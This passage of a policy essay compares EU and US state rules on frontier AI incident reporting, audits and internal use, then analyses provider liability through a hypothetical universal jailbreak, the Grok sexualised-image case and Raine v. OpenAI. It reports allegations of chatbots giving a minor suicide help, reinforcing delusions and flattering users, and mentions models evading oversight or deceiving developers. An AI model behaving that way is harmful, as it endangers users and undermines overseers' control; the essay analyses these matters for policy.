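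In all three states, members of the public can also report a critical safety incident. The authorities must review reports from developers, but they can choose whether to review reports from the public.

### Letting outsiders check

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft of California's law would have required them from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement. New York also dropped its audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

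From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report and give the state the report on request. The Senate's version entitled the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, though the developer could require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. It also barred the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result.

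The rule on financial interests would raise questions about an auditor such as Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the duty as an annual compliance audit. The auditor must check only whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, and need not test the model. A clean audit therefore means little if the framework has few requirements.

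The frameworks do not fill this gap. Stelling and colleagues found that they largely lacked independent oversight, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified, where outsiders are most useful.

California added two more laws on the subject in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, and SB 813 would have let the state recognise private bodies to certify models for developers who wanted a certificate. Neither bill, in that form, would have required a frontier developer to commission an audit.

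The EU Code comes closer to requiring outsiders to test the model itself. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators examine a systemic-risk model before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or an early search finds nobody qualified. Evaluators have often had less than the Code's norm of 20 business days. miclchen collected published testing times in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model's help and spot-checking the results. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the UK's AISI had three working days and its American counterpart had a week. Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April. Many testing times are secret, so these may not be typical, but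 they show that leading signatories were giving some evaluators far less time than the norm while the Commission could not yet punish anyone.

California protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. The protection does not cover reports made directly to outside evaluators such as METR. New York's final law has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState.

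### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois cap them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and even $3 million is a trivial sum for a company of that size.

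The AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). It began with formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, developers of some of the most advanced models received questions about safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another set of questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably the day they went out, because his firm represents providers and saw the process at first hand.

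If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. In late November it was still gathering information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, civil society groups and researchers urged the EU to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

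Four months of questions is not long for a regulator that has to build a case, but Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. The regulator also faces political pressure to hold back, since Donald Trump threatened retaliation when the EU fined Google under another law. A Commission evaluation of a frontier model would show much more about how serious enforcement is than another round of letters.

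The Commission may be giving itself more time to impose fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years.

### Washington's voluntary arrangements

No federal statute requires a developer to have a frontier model tested before release. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

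President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 established the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Anthropic later promised to join. An executive order directs federal agencies and can bind a private company only through powers that Congress has already granted. Joining the clearinghouse is voluntary for developers.

The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The accord's provision for an external auditor resembles the Illinois requirement, but only Illinois can penalise a company that does not hire one.

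The federal government can still act forcefully, as it did in June when it used export controls against Fable 5. That order was binding, but export control law governs who may receive American technology and does not define what developers owe the public. A developer therefore had no published federal standard to meet beforehand.

### A serious jailbreak that has harmed nobody

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 an outside researcher shows a provider a universal jailbreak that gets its public model to help with cyberattacks. The provider reproduces the jailbreak the same day. It finds no sign that anyone else knows the method or that it has caused any harm.

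| Regime | Must the provider report it? | To whom and by when |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Code signatory | Not as a serious incident. If the jailbreak undermines the case for the model's safety, the provider must update its report | AI Office, within five business days of completing the update, which it must do in a reasonable time |
| EU, non-signatory | Not as a serious incident, though it must still assess and reduce the risk | No fixed deadline, but the Commission can demand information |
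| California | No | Nobody |
| New York | No | Nobody |
| Illinois | No | Nobody |
| US federal | No, unless the provider has promised to | Whatever the promise specifies |

None of the three states requires the provider to report the jailbreak, because it fits none of their four descriptions of a critical safety incident. Nobody has stolen weights or suffered harm, no one has lost control of the model, and the model has not deceived its developer. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks, so it would report this one, but another provider could lawfully choose not to.

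The researcher's message still has legal consequences. In all three states, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its management of catastrophic risk. If the provider's website claims that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, a statement that was honest in February has become false by March. Leaving it up could bring a penalty if the jailbreak bears on catastrophic risk. The provider could also face a penalty if its framework promises to fix such flaws within a set time and it misses that deadline. A researcher who keeps a dated copy of the report can later show what the company knew.

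Suppose the provider's fix is incomplete. On 8 March an extortionist uses a variation of the method to write software that shuts down a hospital, and one patient dies. The provider learns on 10 March that its model was involved. If the hospital is in Lyon, a signatory has until 20 March to report the death, or until 12 March if the disruption to the hospital was serious and irreversible. If the hospital is in Fresno, California's law appears to require no report, because one death is far below the threshold of 50, a person directed the attack, and the provider never lost control of the model.

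A duty to report serious jailbreaks before anyone gets hurt would give governments time to warn hospitals or check other companies' models. However, officials would receive many minor findings, and after June 2026 researchers may fear that any report will lead to a ban. Both problems would be smaller if the duty covered only jailbreaks that the provider has reproduced and found to give real help with mass harm, and if reports went to a technical body such as CAISI. With those limits, the case for the duty is strong, because current state laws mostly apply only after an injury.

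### What a company avoids by not releasing a model

In California, a company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model. Giving the model to 50 selected partners for their own use requires the same report as a public launch. A company that gives no outsider access owes no report, because it has not deployed the model, even if it uses the model for a year to write code and design its next one. The public may not learn that such a model exists.

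The European position is less certain. The duty to notify the Commission depends on training, and under the Commission's guidelines, the duties for systemic-risk models start with the main training run. That reading fits a model intended for the market, but the preamble to the AI Act exempts a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that research on its next model falls within the exemption, and a regulator could reply that the next model is a product. Until the Commission or a court decides, a provider that never releases a model can plausibly argue that it need not undergo the outside evaluation and monitoring that release would bring.

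The state laws go furthest towards closing this gap. A large developer's framework must cover the theft of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. METR says testing at release comes too late to prevent such dangers. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Incident reports must cover internal models too.

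California lets the developer choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, whereas New York's office has to agree to one. The summaries are confidential in both states, so outside researchers cannot check them. They cover only the assessments the company carried out, so a framework that provides for few assessments will produce few summaries. The laws also give officials no express power to order the company to stop using the model.

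Legal duties that begin at release probably give companies only a small incentive to withhold models, because leading developers already publish system cards and a report costs little compared with the income from a popular model. The larger problem is that a company can benefit from an unreleased model while the public knows nothing about it. Illinois may partly address this in 2028, when an auditor checking compliance with the whole framework will also have to examine how the company handles the risks of internal use.

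## Who is responsible when a released model does harm

A provider can publish every legally required report on time, and someone may still be harmed through its model. Reporting rules mostly cover what a provider owes to regulators. They leave open who is responsible to the injured person, partly because "responsible" has at least four senses. A party may have caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it, deserve blame for it, or have to pay for it.

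Suppose a software firm builds a provider's model into an advice app for locksmiths. The provider's contract requires the firm to check that its users are locksmiths, but the firm drops the check because it deters new customers. A burglar signs up, asks how to open a certain lock, uses the answer to enter a pensioner's house, and injures her when she wakes.

The burglar caused the injury, with some help from the app. The provider had a duty to guard against such misuse. If it met that duty by inspecting each firm's checks twice a year, and the firm dropped its check just after an inspection, the provider deserves no blame. The firm deserves some blame for giving up a safeguard for the sake of sales, but far less than the burglar. The burglar has no money, so a public fund for victims of violent crime pays for the injured woman's treatment, although the state did nothing wrong.

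If another locksmith had warned the provider about the missing check a month earlier, the provider would share the blame, even though its part in causing the injury would be the same. Arguments about AI often miss the differences between causing a harm, being to blame for it, and owing something because of it. A company that shows the user is to blame may still owe something, and a critic who shows that a model's answer contributed to a harm still has to show that the company was at fault.

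### Whether wide release increases the provider's duty

The argument that the provider is responsible starts from the widely accepted principle that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can reasonably reduce it has a duty to do so. Five premises apply this principle to public release.

1. By letting anyone sign up, the provider exposes many more people to the model's failures and misuse.
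2. It can foresee that some users will misuse the model, and roughly how.
3. It keeps control of a hosted model, because it can change the safeguards, close accounts or withdraw the model.
4. It knows more about the model's weaknesses than anyone else.
5. It profits from the model's use.

If these premises hold, a provider that opens a model to everyone owes more care than one that lends it to 50 vetted firms.

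One objection to the first premise is that wide release multiplies benefits as well as risks. Those benefits may justify the release, but they don't excuse the provider from taking cheap precautions afterwards, and the cost of precautions per user falls as the number of users grows. A $1 million fix costs $20,000 per user for 50 users and two cents per user for 50 million.

One objection to holding a provider responsible for foreseeable misuse is that it foresees misuse only as a carmaker foresees drunk driving, without knowing who will do it or when. The provider should still take general measures, such as monitoring for well-known kinds of abuse. Once someone has shown it a working method of misuse, it has to deal with that method.

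A provider's control over its model is imperfect, since classifiers that stop attackers also block harmless requests. A harder objection to basing the duty on control is that a provider could escape it by publishing the weights. But the provider has full control over whether to publish, so in that case its duty applies earlier, when it makes that decision.

Outsiders often know about a jailbreak before the provider does, so the fourth premise is not always true. Even then, only the provider can search its logs to see whether anyone is using the method.

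Profit is the weakest reason for imposing a duty of care, because a charity that gives toys away owes children the same care as a shop that sells toys. Profit matters more in deciding who should pay for injuries, because a company that earns money from millions of users can spread the cost of rare injuries across all of them, and an injured person cannot.

### Deliberate misuse and general-purpose tools

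The first of two objections to the argument as a whole is that a user who deliberately misuses a model is solely responsible for the harm. Common-law courts have traditionally held that a person's free and knowing choice to harm someone breaks the chain of causation from anyone who acted earlier. If a burglar injures a pensioner with a crowbar, for example, the shop that sold the crowbar is not treated as having caused the injury.

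The rule has an exception when the likelihood of someone's wrongdoing is what made an act careless. In that case, the wrongdoing does not free the careless party from liability, according to the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken street door may have to compensate a tenant who is attacked by an intruder. Providers build safeguards because they expect deliberate misuse, so the exception covers a provider whose safeguards are careless, but not one whose careful safeguards are defeated by a determined attacker. The provider's share of the blame does not reduce the user's.

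The other objection is that people don't blame knife makers for stabbings, and a language model has more uses than a knife. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the US Supreme Court protected the seller of video recorders because the recorders had substantial lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held that a company can be liable if it promotes its product for unlawful copying. Both are copyright cases, so they offer only an analogy, but they suggest that a maker of general-purpose tools loses some of its protection when it advertises a harmful use.

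A hosted model also differs from a knife because requests run on the provider's computers, and the provider can refuse them, as a print shop can refuse to print a forged passport. A knife maker takes no part in a stabbing and could not stop it. The print shop comparison is a little unfair to providers, because no employee sees most requests and automated checks make mistakes. It supports a duty to take reasonable precautions, but not a duty to prevent all misuse. Open weights run on someone else's machine are closer to the knife, because the developer does not handle the requests.

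### Four harder cases

Suppose a user spends weeks bypassing a model's safeguards and then uses the model to attack a company. The provider had good classifiers, paid outsiders to try to break them and monitored for abuse. It met its duty and deserves little or no blame. But once it learns how the user bypassed the safeguards, it has to block that method. If a second attacker used the same method a month later, the provider would have a much weaker defence.

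A firm that downloads open weights, removes the safeguards and sells the result as an "uncensored" assistant has made a new product, and should bear the main responsibility for the harm it causes. But the original provider could expect someone to do this, because safety training is easy to undo in open weights. If the provider tested only the version that refuses dangerous requests, it deserves part of the blame for any harm the modified version causes.

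Ignoring a report is worse. Take the nurse who finds that a chatbot gives the wrong dose for 7% of certain questions about children's medicine, and suppose parents ask 1,000 such questions a day. If the provider ignores her for two weeks, parents receive 980 wrong answers. A careful provider might have needed three days to reproduce the error and put up a warning, so 770 of those answers came after it should have acted. The parents did nothing wrong, so no deliberate misuse breaks the chain of causation. The provider could argue that it missed her report among a flood of worthless ones. That excuse is fair if the flood was sudden, but less so if the company has long employed too few people to read its reports.

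Sometimes an attacker could have got the same help from a weaker model. This weakens the claim that the provider caused the harm, and it may also reduce the provider's duty, because blocking the request would have protected nobody. But as with severity ratings, providers could then cite one another's flaws as an excuse. Courts have faced a similar problem when two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed, and many US courts let the owner recover damages from whoever started either fire. The excuse is also weaker for images than for information, because an abusive picture of someone harms that person even if another program could have made one.

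### The Grok images

In December 2025 xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, opened the image tools of its chatbot Grok to all users of the social network X. Users could get a sexualised picture of a real person by supplying a photograph and a short request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days (about 190 a minute), including 23,000 that appeared to depict children, as Gantert reports in *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

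The company almost certainly learned of this soon, because the images appeared on its own network. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, the British communications regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it four days to explain what it had done to protect users.

It is less clear what the company knew before the launch. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examines the three annual risk reports that X produced under the Act. None of them assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The paper also cites press reports of internal documents, which suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. In its lawsuit, quoted in HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Virginia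 claims that most major developers had designed their products to refuse such requests, while Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent".

The company could change the tool and did so repeatedly. In January it limited image generation to paying users, then restricted edits showing people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". According to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*, reporters still got sexualised images in early February, even after telling Grok that the people shown had not consented. Ofcom says the company later stopped people in the UK from making pornographic images in the standalone Grok app. The slow progress may mean the problem was hard to fix or the company did not try hard enough, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

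xAI's defence is that users deliberately broke its terms and bypassed its safeguards. It says it screens every prompt and image and wants offenders prosecuted. It has also sued users, including one accused of bypassing Grok's protections to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026).

People who made such images deserve blame, but the company had advertised a "spicy mode", and if simple requests were enough to produce them, many users had no safeguard to defeat. Virginia says the weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". If the state can prove this, its case will resemble *Grokster* more than the video recorder case.

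Terms of service can also affect where an alleged victim may sue, though a victim who never opened an account has not agreed to them. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator, sued in New York over sexually explicit images of her that she says Grok made. xAI then sued her in Texas, claiming that its terms barred her from suing in New York. In October a judge refused to dismiss xAI's suit, according to *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit* (Clough, 2026).

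By early December 2026, no court or regulator appeared to have decided whether the company was liable for the images. Virginia and Oregon had become the first US states to sue, under consumer protection laws. A proposed class action was going ahead in California after a judge refused to pause or move it, as Konnath reports in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* (2026). The European Commission's investigation of X was still open. As of October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not issued a provisional view. It also said that gaps in British law prevented it from investigating how the standalone app created illegal images. Parliament has a duty to close those gaps, regardless of what the company did.

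### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it about suicide. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, they accuse OpenAI of distributing a defective product that gave a minor suicide instructions, and of failing to warn about known dangers. Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, so the update played no part in his death.

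The parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm during the conversations. OpenAI says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both claims could be true. The month the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argues that he misused the product and broke terms that forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm, and that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11. The terms are a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI had a duty to protect him, because forbidding a use shows that the company foresaw it, and a rule in a contract does little to protect a distressed teenager. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts matter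 more to whether ChatGPT caused his death, since a court could find that OpenAI was careless and still doubt that its carelessness led to it.

After the lawsuit, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s. This shows that the company could change how the chatbot handled such conversations, though a later improvement does not prove that the earlier design was careless.

The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, rely on the same point in a lawsuit filed in October 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that OpenAI alerted nobody although it had the technical means to flag dangerous conversations. A general duty to alert parents would have drawbacks, since some teenagers would stop asking for help and others have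 reason to fear their parents. Restricting the conversation or passing it to a trained person would avoid some of these drawbacks.

*Raine* appears to have had no verdict by early December 2026. The clearest ruling so far in the wider litigation concerned Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. In April, a federal judge let his estate's lawsuit continue alongside a separate state lawsuit over his mother's death, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge decided only that the two cases were different enough to run at the same time, and did not rule on whether OpenAI was at fault.

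### Negligence and defective products

Lawyers in such cases usually make several claims at once. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) lists product liability, negligence and wrongful death among the claims in the Habib lawsuit and two others. Negligence concerns how the company behaved, while product liability concerns what it sold. The details vary by state, but the table sets out the main differences and includes the European Union's new rules for comparison.

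| | US negligence | US product liability | EU Directive 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the injured person must show | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | A dangerous design or an inadequate warning caused the harm | The product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and this caused the harm |
| Whether a chatbot counts as a product | It need not be one | Unsettled, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims against Character.AI go ahead | Software counts, including AI systems |
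| Whether the company's knowledge matters | Yes, including what it should have known | Often, especially in claims about warnings | Only the best knowledge available to anyone matters |
| Effect of another person's deliberate misuse | It may defeat the claim if the company could not foresee it | It may defeat the claim if the company could not foresee it | It does not reduce what the company owes the victim if a defect also contributed |

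The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state applies it through national law. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. That defence fails if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, while the product remains within the maker's control. A provider can update a hosted model at any time, so it will usually remain in control until it withdraws the model.

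The directive is harder to apply to open weights. It treats a firm as the maker of a new version if the firm substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market. This rule fits a firm that sells an "uncensored" assistant. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it may not cover some publishers of open weights.

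Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. Humiliation or loss of privacy does not count on its own. If someone altered a woman's photograph with Grok, she would need a medically recognised psychological injury to claim compensation, or would have to sue under another law. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product. A provider could therefore argue that a chatbot's bad advice is only information, while an injured user could argue that software that gives such advice is defective. Courts have not yet ruled on this, and neither dispute will settle it because the harms in both came before the new rules.

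### When a report becomes evidence

A dated report from an outsider is good evidence that a provider knew about a flaw. It can help prove negligence, and in many US states it can support punitive damages, which a company pays on top of compensation. A provider may therefore prefer not to receive such reports.

Suppose a flaw will injure ten people, each with a claim worth $1 million. Without a report, each has a 20% chance of winning, so the provider expects to pay $2 million. With a report on file, the chance rises to 80%. If the report leads to a slow fix that prevents half the injuries, the provider expects to pay the other five $4 million, twice what it would expect to pay without the report. Receiving the report saves it money only if the fix prevents more than three quarters of the injuries. These figures are invented, but the temptation to avoid reports is probably greatest for a provider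 that expects to fix flaws slowly or badly.

There is no good public evidence that any provider has turned away safety reports to avoid liability for what it would learn, and several providers pay for them. X's failure to assess Grok in its risk reports is consistent with that motive, but a narrow reading of the law would also explain it. Courts also limit how much ignorance protects a company, because negligence covers what it should have known. But the injured person has to show what a reasonable search would have found, which is difficult without the company's records.

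One remedy is to require providers by law to run a reporting channel, record when each report arrives and test for known kinds of failure. Failing to do so would itself break the law. A company could satisfy such a rule with an online form and too few staff to handle the reports, so the rule would also need a deadline for a proper answer. The EU directive has a similar effect because a company cannot use its own ignorance as a defence. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

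Minnesota has gone further with a law that, since August 2026, has allowed penalties of up to $500,000 each time someone uses a company's tool to make a realistic nude image of an identifiable person without consent. A company can't escape the penalty by not knowing how its tool was used, but a thousand images could cost it $500 million, which might drive careful companies out of image editing along with careless ones. xAI has challenged the law as a restriction on free speech. A judge refused to block it before it took effect because the company had waited almost three months to sue, according to Engadget's *Judge refuses xAI's request to stop a Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps* (2026).

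Giving providers credit for acting on reports would make the reports less threatening. California already does this to a small extent. Its courts don't let an injured person use a later repair to prove negligence, because that could discourage companies from making repairs. They do allow such evidence in strict product liability claims. If *Raine* reaches trial, the jury might be able to consider OpenAI's later changes for the strict liability claims but not for the negligence claims. Any further credit should reduce only fines and punitive damages, because an injured person shouldn't receive less compensation when the provider responds well.

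Protecting reporters from lawsuits and bans would bring in more reports, but on its own it would also give a reluctant provider more to fear. It works better if reporters can also send a dated copy to the proposed coordination centre, because a provider then gains nothing by not reading the reports it receives. In the earlier example, a provider that ignored such a report would expect to pay $8 million, since all ten people would be injured and each would have an 80% chance of winning. It would expect to pay $4 million if it fixed the problem slowly, and $800,000 if it fixed it promptly and only one person was injured.
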